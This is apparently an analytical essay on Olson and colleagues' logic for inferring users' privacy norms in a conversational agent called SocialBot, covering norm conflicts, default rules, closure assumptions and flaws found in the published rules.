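2. Revealing the digoxin also reveals her heart condition, so her prohibition covers it too.
3. Revealing a prescription doesn't always reveal a heart condition, so the prohibition counts as an exception to the permission.
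4. The program can't prove that revealing the digoxin is permissible, so it concludes `(impermissible b c)` in Karli's microtheory, where b is telling the colleague about the digoxin.

By definition, Karli therefore believes it is impermissible to mention her digoxin, though she has never considered the question and might well say it was fine if asked. Permissive closure would also make the act impermissible, because her prohibition covers it and her permission is too general to override the prohibition. The result depends on a fact about drugs, so deleting the second `genls` line would change Karli's supposed belief even if her own views stayed the same.

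Philosophers call contexts such as "Karli believes that..." referentially opaque, meaning that replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can make a true statement false. Karli can believe that Sam is her husband without believing that the man who left his umbrella at the clinic is her husband, even if Sam left it there.

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that consent is opaque in the same way. People consent to specific descriptions, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to the logical implications, consequences or more specific aspects of what they agreed to. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean may not have consented to receiving the bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise defines consent as consent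 to an act under a certain description. Karli forbade an act under the description "telling anyone about my heart condition", but not under the description "telling people that I take digoxin".

### Logical omniscience

In modal logics of belief, people believe every consequence of their beliefs, a related problem that *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) calls logical omniscience. In such a logic, someone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would also know all the theorems.

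There are several ways to weaken this assumption. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) describes logics that sort beliefs into levels. Level 0 contains only what the knowledge base explicitly states, and each higher level adds conclusions from the level below. The low levels are meant to require little computation and still be enough for everyday problems. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) separates explicit beliefs, which are in a person's belief base, from implicit ones. A person can explicitly believe p and explicitly believe q without explicitly believing "p and q". In these terms, the program's conclusions about Karli are at most implicit beliefs.

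Neither approach solves the digoxin problem. Logical omniscience attributes to Karli every consequence of her own beliefs, but the program attributes to her a consequence of her norms combined with the program's own knowledge. Even if Karli reasoned perfectly, she couldn't reach the conclusion, because she doesn't know what digoxin is for. Limiting the number of steps wouldn't help much, since the conclusion takes only a few.

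A better solution would be to change the background knowledge. Olson and colleagues define entailment relative to a microtheory, so a programmer could use one that contained only what Karli knows. In the dissertation, Olson makes this background a parameter of the algorithm, but the worked example uses NextKB, the program's own knowledge base. The choice affects both the accuracy of the model and what happens to Karli's secret:

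| Background knowledge | What the program says Karli believes | What the colleague learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program's | Mentioning the digoxin is impermissible | Nothing |
| Karli's | Mentioning the digoxin is permissible | That she has a heart condition, if the colleague knows the drug |

### A false belief that serves her wishes

The second row describes Karli's mind more accurately, but she would probably prefer the first. She presumably made the prohibition to stop people finding out about her heart, and mentioning the digoxin would defeat that purpose. `(impermissible b c)` is the right guide to what the program should do, even if it is a false report of what Karli thinks.

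Part of Olson's dissertation supports reading the predicate this way. In a separate theory of what whole populations believe, Olson doesn't let judgments pass from general acts to specific ones. A population could believe that harming people is impermissible and that war entails harm, without believing that war is impermissible. Individuals can be inconsistent in the same way. Olson says that rules for passing judgments from general acts to specific ones describe ideal practical reasoning. On that reading, `(impermissible b c)` describes what Karli would think if she were consistent and knew everything the program knows.

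The difference matters when the program uses its model for anything other than deciding whether to speak. If a nurse asked Karli for a list of her prescriptions, Karli would include the digoxin, but the model predicts that she would object. The model would also produce bad explanations, such as "Karli doesn't want you to know that she takes digoxin," which is false and gives away what she wanted to hide.

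This defence of the ascription is much weaker for permissions. Suppose that Karli had allowed the program to share her prescriptions and had never mentioned her heart. The program would infer that she permits it to reveal the digoxin, and the colleague would learn about her condition. O'Neill rejects this kind of transfer, from a general proposal to a more specific aspect of it. Permissive closure also infers consent from silence, which O'Neill warns against. People may say nothing because they haven't noticed what is going on or are afraid of what would happen if they objected.

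Olson admits that the rules will produce undesirable inferences when a speaker hasn't stated every exception, but considers this reasonably safe because the speaker can add exceptions later. That works when Karli knows what to exclude, but she doesn't know that she needs an exception for digoxin. By the time she finds out, the colleague may already know about her heart.

A program could catch some of these cases by running the entailment test twice, once with all its knowledge and once with only common knowledge. If the answers differed, it could ask Karli, "One of your prescriptions would show that you have a heart condition. May I still mention it?" Her reply would be testimony about the actual question, so the program would no longer have to guess. In the version where she never mentioned her heart, the program would find her permission and no prohibition both times, so it would also need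 to check whether the act reveals anything new.

### What Karli thinks Jan permits

Karli may also have beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) calls a belief first-order if its content doesn't mention beliefs, and second-order if it is about first-order beliefs. The belief that Jan is in Paris is first-order. If Karli tells SocialBot, "Jan doesn't mind if you tell people she likes beer," she expresses a second-order belief.

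SocialBot shouldn't store this in Jan's microtheory, because it would then reveal Jan's taste in drinks on Karli's word. Putting `(permissible b c)` in Karli's microtheory would also be wrong, since that would mean that *Karli* permits it. A programmer might try this in Karli's microtheory:

`(ist-Information (SocialModelMtFn Jan) (permissible b c))`

But `(SocialModelMtFn Jan)` is SocialBot's model of Jan, and Karli's may be quite different. The belief needs a third microtheory, which we could call `KarliOnJanMt`. *Agents as reasoners, observers or believers* (Giunchiglia, Giunchiglia and Serafini, 1995) uses this kind of structure, representing each agent's beliefs, and each agent's view of the other agents' beliefs, as separate but connected logical theories.

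Nested microtheories can therefore store the belief, but deciding what else `KarliOnJanMt` should contain is harder. If it inherits from SocialBot's model of Jan, Karli will appear to know everything that Jan has told SocialBot in private. Coumes and colleagues criticize Saša Buvač's 1996 logic of contexts for similarly assuming that everyone knows what everyone else thinks. If `KarliOnJanMt` inherits nothing, Karli will appear not to know what Jan has said in front of her.

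*Mind the Perspective* (2026) constructs each point of view from another one instead. Its rule for a character *a* is:

P ⊨ Bₐφ if and only if P⁽ᵃ|ᴾ⁾ ⊨ φ

An agent *a* believes φ according to perspective P if and only if φ is true in the perspective that the system constructs for *a* from P. To find out what Karli thinks Jan permits, the system would construct Karli's perspective and then construct Jan's from it. SocialBot could do something similar by applying its norm rules only to the statements by Jan that Karli has heard. Jan's private instructions would then not affect the result.

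The closure assumptions cause more trouble here. If Karli has never heard Jan say anything about privacy, prohibitive closure in `KarliOnJanMt` implies that Karli thinks Jan forbids everything, when Karli may have no opinion about what Jan forbids. SocialBot has good reason to keep quiet about Jan as a precaution, but it can't infer from this what Karli thinks.

The number of microtheories also grows quickly. Ten users require ten models of themselves and ninety models of one another. One more level, such as what Karli thinks Jan thinks Sam permits, could add hundreds. A program could create these only when needed, or limit the nesting, as *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* does by giving each agent a maximum depth of reasoning.

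Even one person's norms can depend on what someone else knows. Karli might say, "You may tell Sam about the party once Jan knows." The condition is a statement about a statement, so it doesn't fit the 2026 definition of a context, which allows only first-order statements. NextKB's language can express it with `ist-Information`, but SocialBot would also have to find out when Jan heard about the party from someone else.

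## When one person's statements conflict

Karli told her agent, "Do not share my medical records," and later, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." Prescriptions are medical records, so the first statement forbids telling her husband, Sam, what she takes, while the second permits it. Most listeners would treat the later statement as an exception. A program needs rules to do the same, and those rules must also give sensible answers when Karli speaks in the opposite order or when neither statement is an exception to the other.

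### Three kinds of conflict

Two norms conflict when their evaluations are inconsistent, their contexts can hold at the same time and some act falls under both. Following the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, Olson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict by how the two norms' behaviours compare.

| Kind | Ross's term | How the behaviours compare | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Total-total | Both norms cover the same acts | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not share my medical records" |
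| Indirect | Total-partial | One norm covers everything the other does, and more | "Do not share my medical records" and "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" |
| Intersecting | Intersection | The norms share some acts, but each also covers others | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" |

In the intersecting example, the norms conflict only over sharing a record in a way that upsets Sam. The agent could share a record without upsetting him, or upset him in some other way.

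An obligation also conflicts with a statement that the same act is optional. The 2026 rules do not detect this conflict because they treat both as permissions.

### Newer, more specific or more authoritative

Designers of multi-agent systems usually settle conflicts with three strategies, which have Latin names from law:

- *Lex posterior* prefers the newer norm.
- *Lex specialis* prefers the more specific norm.
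- *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher authority.

Authority can't settle conflicts between Karli's statements, since she made all of them. The other two strategies can disagree. Suppose she first says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," and later, "Do not share my medical records." *Lex posterior* favours the later ban, while *lex specialis* favours the more specific instruction to share with her children. A program that uses both strategies needs another rule to choose between them, and Olson complains that existing systems apply them ad hoc.

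Many of these systems also rewrite the norms they store. After Karli mentions her husband, the ban on sharing her records might become a ban on sharing them with anyone but him. Her next statement changes the ban again, and over time the program has to track a long chain of edits. A program that follows the rules for norm frames avoids this by leaving every frame unchanged and working out the result each time.

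### The 2024 calculus

In 2024, Olson and colleagues tried to derive these strategies from deontic logic. Their Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus describes how a judgment of one behaviour passes to related behaviours. It starts from the principle behind Ross's paradox, that an obligation extends to whatever the obligatory behaviour guarantees. For example, anyone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Obligations therefore pass up from specific behaviours to general ones.

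Prohibitions pass down, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that doing q guarantees p, as telling Sam about a prescription guarantees sharing a medical record.
2. Then avoiding p guarantees avoiding q.
3. If p is impermissible, avoiding p is obligatory.
4. By the principle for obligations, avoiding q is also obligatory, so q is impermissible.

A statement that something is optional has a weaker effect in each direction:

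| What Karli said about a behaviour | What follows for more general behaviours | What follows for more specific behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligatory | Obligatory | Nothing |
| Optional | Not impermissible | Not obligatory |
| Impermissible | Nothing | Impermissible |

Each of these inferences is a default rule, a device Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. It has a prerequisite, a conclusion and justifications, which are assumptions that nothing known may contradict. For prohibitions, the prerequisite is that Karli has forbidden a behaviour that includes the act, in a context that now holds. The conclusion is that she believes the act is impermissible. The justifications are that she hasn't since said anything to the contrary about the act, a more specific version of it, or anything between the act and the behaviour she forbade.

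Upward and downward inferences fail in different ways. If Karli says "You must help cook" and later "Do not cook", the ban covers all helping with the cooking, so it cancels the whole obligation. But if she says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables", most of the ban still applies. The program may no longer infer that helping her is impermissible, but it still infers that cooking peppers without her is.

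Default rules can lead to several incompatible sets of conclusions, depending on which rule the program applies first. Piazza and Sabatini accept this, and in their logic a conclusion follows if it belongs to at least one of the sets. That would be awkward for Karli's agent, because one set might allow a disclosure that another forbids. The 2024 calculus uses time stamps and a fixed order of rules to get a single set. Olson notes that this assumes that nobody makes two inconsistent statements at the same moment and that the background knowledge is consistent and free of cycles.

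In their 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis*, the principle that a more specific norm overrides a more general one, a "red herring". Suppose someone says, "You must cook on Monday," and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." Cooking vegetables on Monday morning is impermissible, and a system with *lex specialis* would forbid it because the second norm is more specific. Olson and colleagues argue that the norms don't conflict, because an obligation to cook isn't an obligation to cook vegetables, and the agent can fulfil it by cooking something else. In their view, real conflicts are always settled in favour of the newer statement.

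### Which norm is broader

The 2026 rules use the entailment test to compare two norms. Telling Sam about a prescription entails sharing a medical record, but not the reverse, so the ban on sharing records is broader than the permission to tell him and *subsumes* it. Norm A subsumes norm B when A covers every behaviour that B covers, and *strictly* subsumes B if B doesn't also subsume A.

Olson and colleagues state their definition of subsumption backwards. As printed, A subsumes B when A's behaviour entails B's, so the permission to tell Sam about prescriptions would subsume the ban on sharing records. Their proofs require the opposite definition. In the proof of the first theorem, they assume that the prohibition subsumes the permission and infer that the permission's behaviour entails the prohibition's.

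Their definition of "intersect" has the same problem. As printed, two descriptions intersect at a third if both entail it. By this definition, telling Sam and telling Jan intersect at telling someone, even though a norm about Sam need not apply to Jan. Any two descriptions would intersect, because every description entails the empty conjunction, `(and)`. The proofs again use the opposite direction, where the intersection consists of acts that entail both descriptions.

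Neither slip affects the program, because its code uses `entails` directly and never mentions "subsume" or "intersect".

### The rules under prohibitive closure

Inference Rule 1 works out what Karli permits. With clearer variable names and fewer arguments, it is:

```
(<== (permissible ?act ?now)
     (isa ?yes Permission)
     (behavior ?yes ?yesAct)
     (entails ?act ?yesAct)
     (context ?yes ?yesWhen)
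     (entails ?now ?yesWhen)
     (uninferredSentence
       (permissionDefeated ?yes ?yesAct ?act ?now)))
```

In English, Karli believes that `?act` is permissible in the situation `?now` if she has stated a permission that covers the act, the permission's context holds, and the program can't prove that a prohibition defeats the permission.

A prohibition can defeat a permission in two ways. Both require the prohibition to be active in the current situation. If `?no` is the prohibition and `?noAct` is its behaviour, the remaining conditions are:

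```
Exception 1.1:
  (normPriorToNorm ?yes ?no)
  (entails ?yesAct ?noAct)

Exception 1.2:
  (entails ?act ?noAct)
  (uninferredSentence (entails ?yesAct ?noAct))
```

Exception 1.1 is an override. Karli stated the prohibition after the permission, and the prohibition covers everything the permission covers, so the permission has no effect while the prohibition is active. Exception 1.2 is a carve-out. The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers, so the permission stops applying only where the two norms overlap. The carve-out has no condition about time.

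Together, the two exceptions mean that when an active prohibition covers an act, a permission for that act holds only if Karli stated it after the prohibition and it is at least as specific.

Prohibitive closure then deals with everything else:

```
(<== (impermissible ?act ?now)
     (uninferredSentence (permissible ?act ?now)))
```

If the program can't prove that an act is permissible, it concludes that the act is impermissible, whether Karli banned it or never mentioned it.

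The table shows which norm wins, for acts that both norms cover in a situation where both are active.

| How the behaviours compare | Prohibition first, then permission | Permission first, then prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are the same | Permission | Prohibition |
| The prohibition is broader | Permission | Prohibition |
| The prohibition is narrower | Prohibition | Prohibition |
| They only overlap | Prohibition | Prohibition |

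The prohibition prevails in six of the eight cases. The top two rows follow *lex posterior*, and the row for narrower prohibitions follows *lex specialis*. When the norms only overlap, neither is more specific, and the rules default to caution.

### Four theorems, with Karli's statements

Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about these outcomes. Each concerns a permission and a prohibition that are both active, where an obligation counts as a permission.

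Theorem 1 is about exceptions to earlier bans. Karli says, "Do not share my medical records," and then, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." When her husband, Sam, asks about her prescriptions, the agent may tell him. The permission covers the answer, and there is no override, because the ban came first. There is also no carve-out, because telling Sam about a prescription always means sharing a medical record, so the permission lies wholly inside the ban. If Karli's mother asks, the permission doesn't cover the answer, and prohibitive closure makes it impermissible. The theorem also applies if Karli never stated a ban, in which case her permission is an exception to the default.

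In Theorem 2, Karli first says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," and later, "Do not share my medical records." The ban is newer and covers everything the obligation covers, so it overrides the obligation, and the agent stops telling the children about Karli's health conditions.

This is the most debatable of the four results. Lawyers have a maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, which would keep the children as an exception. Karli may have fallen out with her children and meant to include them in the ban, or she may have been thinking of strangers and assumed that what she had said about the children still applied. The rules always apply the ban to the children. Wrongly withholding private information is usually less harmful than wrongly sharing it, but it could do serious harm if the children need to know about an inherited heart condition.

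Under Theorem 3, a narrow ban is an exception to a broader permission, whichever was stated first. Karli has said, "You may share my medical records," and also, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The agent may therefore tell her husband, Sam, her blood type but not her prescriptions.

As a result, Karli can't lift a narrow ban with a general permission. Suppose she is pregnant and made the ban so that Sam wouldn't hear about her prenatal vitamins before she told him herself. A month later everybody knows about the pregnancy, and she says, "You may share my medical records." The ban on telling Sam about her prescriptions still applies. To lift it, she has to mention Sam and her prescriptions again, which she may not think to do.

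A general ban, such as "Do not share my medical records", therefore cancels an earlier narrow permission, while a general permission, such as "You may share my medical records", never cancels an earlier narrow ban. This result suits an agent that looks after private information, but the rules produce it by treating a person's later, general statements in two different ways.

Theorem 4 covers intersecting norms. Karli has said, "You may share my medical records," and, "Do not upset my husband." The ban overrides the permission when sharing a record would upset her husband, Sam, again regardless of which statement came first. As with the cooking smells that might wake her son, the program can apply the ban only if it predicts Sam's reaction.

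### How far a permission reaches

If Karli says, "You may share my preferences," Inference Rule 1 extends the permission to more specific acts, such as telling Jan that Karli likes soup.

Possible-worlds semantics doesn't allow this step, because in the acceptable world that makes Karli's permission true, the agent might reveal only that she likes AI. In this semantics, as in the 2024 calculus, permission for a behaviour implies permission only for more general ones, such as telling someone something.

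Olson defends the change on practical grounds. Speakers can add exceptions later. People also never have complete evidence about what others permit, so anyone who acts on other people's norms has to make reasonable assumptions.

A stronger argument for it is that every act an agent can perform is more specific than the permission that covers it. When SocialBot shares a preference, it tells a particular person about a particular preference of Karli's. If permissions didn't pass down to more specific acts, "You may share my preferences" wouldn't settle whether SocialBot could answer any particular question, and under prohibitive closure SocialBot would have to refuse every time. A system that checks particular acts against general permissions needs some rule of this kind.

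The rule is harder to defend for obligations. "You must feed my cat" means that some suitable way of feeding the cat will do. The 2026 rules turn this obligation into a permission to feed the cat, which also covers feeding it chocolate until Karli forbids that. In the 2024 calculus, the obligation implies nothing about chocolate.

Passing permissions down also undermines the argument that *lex specialis* is a red herring. In the 2024 calculus, "You may share my medical records" doesn't conflict with "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", because the permission doesn't extend to prescriptions. In the 2026 system it does, so the two statements conflict, and the program needs the carve-out exception to restore the preference for narrow bans.

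### The rules under permissive closure

For acts such as walking or sitting, Olson and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that people permit whatever they haven't forbidden. Inference Rule 2, which mirrors Inference Rule 1, handles these cases. It makes an act impermissible if Karli has stated an active prohibition that covers it and the program can't prove that a permission defeats that prohibition. Permissive closure then permits everything else.

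A programmer has to choose one pair of rules for each kind of act. With both pairs in force, the reasoning could become circular, because proving an act permissible could depend on failing to prove it impermissible, which would depend on failing to prove it permissible.

Inference Rule 2 has only one exception. A permission defeats a prohibition if the permission is active and meets these two conditions:

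```
Exception 2.1:
  (normPriorToNorm ?no ?yes)
  (entails ?yesAct ?noAct)
```

The permission has to be newer than the prohibition and at least as specific. But the exception omits a third condition that it needs, which is that the permission covers the act in question. Suppose Karli bans sharing her medical records and then lets the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions. Her mother asks whether she has dementia. The ban covers the answer, so the program checks for a permission that defeats the ban:

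1. Karli stated the permission about her husband after the ban.
2. She is married, so the permission is active.
3. Telling her husband about a prescription entails sharing a medical record.

All the conditions hold, so the permission defeats the whole ban. The program can't prove that telling her mother about the dementia is impermissible, so permissive closure makes it permissible. The exception for Sam therefore permits sharing any of Karli's records with anyone.

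Adding `(entails ?act ?yesAct)` to the exception fixes this, because a permission then protects only the acts it covers, which is surely what the rule was meant to do. The 2026 paper's wording has the same gap as the code in Olson's dissertation. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure for private information, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

### "At work" in one slot or the other

Both exceptions to Inference Rule 1 compare the behaviours of the two norms. They check that each norm's context holds in the current situation, but they don't compare the contexts with each other. Whether a condition is recorded in the behaviour slot or the context slot can therefore determine which norm prevails.

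Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my records at work," and later, "You may share my records." The agent is at work, and Jan asks to see Karli's records. A programmer could put "at work" in either slot of the frame for the ban.

With "at work" in the context slot, both norms have the same behaviour, sharing Karli's records:

1. The permission is active and covers showing the records to Jan.
2. The ban is active too, because the agent is at work.
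3. There is no override, because the ban is older than the permission.
4. There is no carve-out, because the permission's behaviour entails the ban's. They are identical.
5. The permission survives, so the agent may show Jan the records.

With "at work" in the behaviour slot, the ban is on sharing-records-at-work, and it has an empty context:

1. The permission is active and covers showing the records to Jan.
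2. The ban is active and covers this too, provided that the plan mentions where the sharing will take place.
3. There is no override, because the ban is still older than the permission.
4. There is a carve-out, because sharing records doesn't entail sharing them at work.
5. The permission fails, and prohibitive closure makes it impermissible to show Jan the records.

Karli's words are the same in both cases, and so are the facts. The slot matters for only one of the four ways to combine a general statement with a statement about work:

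| Karli's statements, in order | "At work" in the context slot | "At work" in the behaviour slot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban at work, then general permission | Allowed at work | Forbidden at work |
| General permission, then ban at work | Forbidden at work | Forbidden at work |
| General ban, then permission at work | Allowed at work | Allowed at work |
| Permission at work, then general ban | Forbidden at work | Forbidden at work |

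In the first row, Karli may have dropped her objection to sharing at work, or she may have been describing her general policy and expected the agent to remember the exception. The rules already resolve this ambiguity when the ban is about a person. If she had said, "Do not share my records with Jan," and then, "You may share my records," the ban on sharing with Jan would remain as an exception. There seems to be no good reason to keep a ban about a colleague but drop one about the workplace.

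"At work" would probably go in the context slot. Olson's language rules put places and times there, and being at work passes the test for contexts because the agent can be at work before it shares anything. The program would then show Jan the records.

In their 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues criticise earlier work by the philosopher John Horty, who also used default logic to resolve conflicts, for allowing exceptions only in a norm's context. They say they consider the behaviour as well, but in their rules, only the behaviour affects which norm counts as more specific. A program could instead treat a ban as more specific if either its behaviour or its context is narrower. Karli's ban on sharing at work would then hold whether the programmer put the condition in the behaviour or the context.

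A similar problem can arise with "my husband". Suppose Karli, who is married to Sam, says, "Do not share my records with my husband," and later, "You may share my records with people." The frame for the ban has her marriage in its context slot, but its behaviour slot identifies the recipient only by the variable `?hubby`. If the program compares only the behaviour slots, `?hubby` can match any recipient, so the ban appears as broad as the permission. The program then follows the newer statement and lets Sam see the records. It keeps the ban only if it replaces `?hubby` with Sam before comparing the behaviours.

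### "Do not share my records; if you do, encrypt them"

The second half of this instruction is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone violates another norm. Another example is Arabella's duty not to call if she hasn't bought a ticket. Piazza and Sabatini list these obligations among the known difficulties for standard deontic logics.

The simplest way to store the instruction is as two norm frames. One has the behaviour "share Karli's records" and the evaluation `Impermissible`. The other has the behaviour "share Karli's records in encrypted form" and the evaluation `Obligatory`. Both contexts are empty. If Jan asks for an encrypted copy, the program reasons like this:

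1. The second frame is an obligation, so it counts as a permission.
2. It is active, and it covers sending Jan an encrypted copy.
3. There is no override, because the ban came first.
4. There is no carve-out, because sharing records in encrypted form entails sharing them.
5. The permission survives, so sending the copy is permissible.

The program has turned Karli's precaution into permission to send anyone her records, as long as they are encrypted. By Theorem 1, it has treated the second half of her instruction as an exception to the first.

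The result also depends on the order of her clauses, even though the order doesn't change what she means. If she had said, "Encrypt my records if you share them, but do not share them," the ban would be newer and would override the obligation, so the agent would refuse Jan.

The 2024 calculus handles these two norms worse. Obligations extend to more general behaviours, so an obligation to share encrypted records entails an obligation to share records. The ban doesn't block this inference because it is older. The calculus would therefore imply that Karli *requires* the agent to share her records.

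Moving "if you do" to the context slot doesn't solve the problem, although the phrase has the form of a condition. The behaviour would be encrypting the records, and the context would be that the agent shares them. But a context must be able to be true before the behaviour happens, and here the agent must encrypt the records before it sends them. Ignoring that requirement wouldn't help. The frame would no longer permit sharing, but it wouldn't make the agent encrypt anything either, because the system uses obligations only as permissions.

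A better encoding replaces the obligation with a second ban, on sharing the records unencrypted. (The behaviour slot can't contain "not", so the knowledge base would need a type of act for unencrypted sharing.) At first this ban adds nothing, because Karli has already forbidden all sharing. It matters once she says, "You may share my records with my doctor." That permission is an exception to the general ban, but the ban on unencrypted sharing limits the permission. The agent may send the doctor the records only in encrypted form, which is very likely what she wants.

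She also implied that if the agent does break her rule, an encrypted disclosure is better than an open one. The norm frames don't capture this preference, because they classify both as impermissible without ranking them. LegalRuleML comes closer with ordered lists, in which an obligation takes effect when someone violates a ban.

### What the consistency result proves

Olson and colleagues say that their theorems show that the rules infer people's beliefs soundly. By this they mean that the inferred beliefs are consistent. If N is everything that Karli has said, the claim is:

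if N ⊢ permissible(b, c), then N ⊬ ¬permissible(b, c)

If the program can prove that a person permits b in context c, it can't also prove that she doesn't. An agent needs this property because otherwise its behaviour could depend on which proof it finds first.

But under prohibitive closure, the property follows almost entirely from the definition of "impermissible". The program concludes that an act is impermissible exactly when it fails to prove that the act is permissible. For any act and situation, it either finds a proof or doesn't, so it can't conclude that the act is both permissible and impermissible. This would be true however bad Inference Rule 1 was, even if it permitted an act whenever the act's description had an even number of statements.

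Consistency therefore doesn't show that the program has understood Karli. Its answer about her encrypted records is consistent but wrong. Each choice of slot also produces a single answer about sharing at work, but the two answers contradict each other.

The four theorems establish more than consistency, because they show which norm takes precedence in each case. Whether that norm *should* take precedence depends on what speakers mean, which no one can prove from the rules, so the evidence would have to come from people like Karli. For example, researchers could give people pairs of statements in both orders and ask what an agent may now do. That would be particularly useful for Theorem 2, where a general ban cancels an earlier exception.

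The theorems also consider only two norms at a time, and new problems appear when there are more. Suppose Karli makes four statements over a year:

1. "Do not share my prescriptions."
2. "Do not tell Sam about my health."
3. "You may share my prescriptions."
4. "You may tell Sam about my health."

She has now withdrawn both bans in the same words she used to make them. Sam asks what prescriptions she takes. Most people would say the agent may tell him.

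Inference Rule 1 gives the opposite answer. The permission to share Karli's prescriptions covers telling Sam about them, but her old ban on telling him about her health also applies. Sharing prescriptions doesn't entail telling Sam, so the rule makes telling him an exception to the permission. Likewise, the old ban on sharing prescriptions makes them an exception to the permission to tell Sam about her health. Each permission would cancel the ban it was meant for, but the other ban defeats it. The rule makes these exceptions whether or not Karli has already withdrawn the ban.

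Under Inference Rule 2, each permission cancels the matching ban, so no ban remains and the agent may answer Sam. Olson and colleagues present the two rules as the same theory with different default assumptions, but here the rules give different answers about an act that all four of Karli's statements cover. Both answers are consistent. To get the right answer under prohibitive closure, Karli would have to add a fifth statement, "You may tell Sam about my prescriptions."

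## Checking a planned action against someone's norms

A planner is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It often works from stored plans, each with a list of actions and the preconditions that must hold before it carries them out. Olson and colleagues make a planner respect someone's norms by putting a normative belief among the preconditions. They call the result a norm-guided plan:

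```
(plan
  (and <condition-1> ... <normative belief> ... <condition-n>)
  (TheList <action-1> ... <action-m>))
```

If the belief is `(permissible b c)`, the program acts only when it can prove that the person permits behaviour b in situation c.

### How SocialBot answers Jan

Suppose Karli has told SocialBot "I like AI" and "You must share my likes about AI", and Jan asks, "What does Karli like?" With the names filled in, SocialBot's plan for replying is roughly this:

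```
preconditions:
  (askingPreference likesType ?object Karli Jan)
  (factsInDiscourse ?d ?d-facts)
  (ist-Information (SocialModelMtFn Karli)
    (likesType Karli ?object))
  (ist-Information (SocialModelMtFn Karli)
    (permissible <SocialBot tells Jan about ?object>
                 ?d-facts))
action:
  (respond ?d (likesType Karli ?object))
```

SocialBot works through the preconditions in order:

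1. It parses Jan's question into the `askingPreference` statement, which records that Jan is asking for something Karli likes.
2. It collects the facts of the conversation into `?d-facts`, to serve as the context.
3. It searches Karli's microtheory for something she likes and finds `ArtificialIntelligence`. If it found nothing, it would reply, "I don't know."
4. It queries whether Karli permits it to tell Jan about this. Her instruction covers telling anyone, so the query succeeds and SocialBot answers that Karli likes artificial intelligence. If the query failed, it would reply, "Sorry I can't say."

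By the last step, `?object` and the listener have definite values, so SocialBot checks a particular disclosure instead of a general policy. This also allows partial answers. In one of Olson's test cases, Plato dislikes juice and soda but has permitted SocialBot to tell Socrates only about the juice. When Socrates asks what Plato dislikes, SocialBot should answer "Juice".

The order of the last two steps leaks information. Suppose Karli likes juice but hasn't let SocialBot tell anyone. If Jan asks whether Karli likes juice, SocialBot finds the preference, but the permission query fails, so it replies "I can't say." If it had no record of her liking juice, it would reply "I don't know." Anyone who has noticed the difference can take "I can't say" as a yes. The test cases count both replies as correct. Giving the same reply in both situations would prevent the leak.

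The check also protects Karli only if it describes what SocialBot does. Olson assumes that the behaviour in the precondition means the same as one of the plan's actions, but a programmer writes the two separately. In the plan above, the check is about telling Jan, while the action posts a reply to the conversation `?d`. If that conversation were a group channel with ten members, SocialBot would tell all ten after checking only whether it could tell Jan. If a plan's author forgot the precondition, there would be no check at all.

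### Why "must" never starts an action

Karli's instruction about AI is an obligation, but SocialBot doesn't mention AI until someone asks. Olson and colleagues describe norms in their system as guard rails, not motivators. The planner proposes an action for some other reason, such as answering Jan, and the norms determine only whether it can go ahead. The program can therefore treat both `Obligatory` and `Optional` frames as permissions.

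The drawback is that an obligation can go unfulfilled without anyone noticing. If Karli says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," and the children never ask, the agent never tells them and records no violation. Olson leaves to future work the question of how obligations should create intentions. To act on Karli's instruction without being asked, an agent would have to work out when to tell the children and whether to tell them again when her health changed.

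Other planners do count omissions. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use a policy language with rules such as this one for a self-driving car:

`r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)`

In English, the rule is that the car must stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there. A plan complies with the policy only if it includes every action that is obligatory at the time, so driving on is a violation. It carries three penalty points, the most on the illustrative scale. When no compliant plan reaches an important goal, the planner can choose the plan with the lowest penalty. An earlier version had an emergency mode that compared plans only by length, so a route past crossing pedestrians could rank equal to a harmless one. In tests in two domains, the penalties produced better plans. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous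 Agents* (2026) also penalises violations instead of ruling them out.

Tummala and Inclezan also distinguish actions that the policy explicitly permits, actions it explicitly prohibits, and "underspecified" actions, which it has no rule about. SocialBot treats prohibited and underspecified actions alike. When defeasible rules conflict in Tummala and Inclezan's language, the programmer has to write `prefer(d1, d2)` to give one priority over the other, whereas SocialBot works out the priority itself from the order and breadth of Karli's statements.

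### 1,536 dialogues

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, and then another user asks about the first user's preferences. SocialBot gave the expected answer every time.

Data point 766 is an intersecting conflict. Plato says he likes juice and soda. He then says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and, "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the expected answer is "I can't say."

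SocialBot has to check each drink:

- **Juice:** Plato's permission covers telling Socrates about juice, but so does his ban, because juice is a drink. Sharing a preference about juice doesn't always mean telling Socrates, so the ban counts as an exception to the permission. SocialBot withholds the juice even though Plato gave the permission later.
- **Soda:** No permission covers soda, so SocialBot withholds it by default.

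The perfect score shows that the parser, the rules for conflicts and the planner work together on sentences of this kind. That is an achievement, since a mistake in any part of the system could have produced a wrong answer. But the sentences follow a few templates about a single kind of action, and Olson and a colleague had written 57 extra language rules for privacy norms like these.

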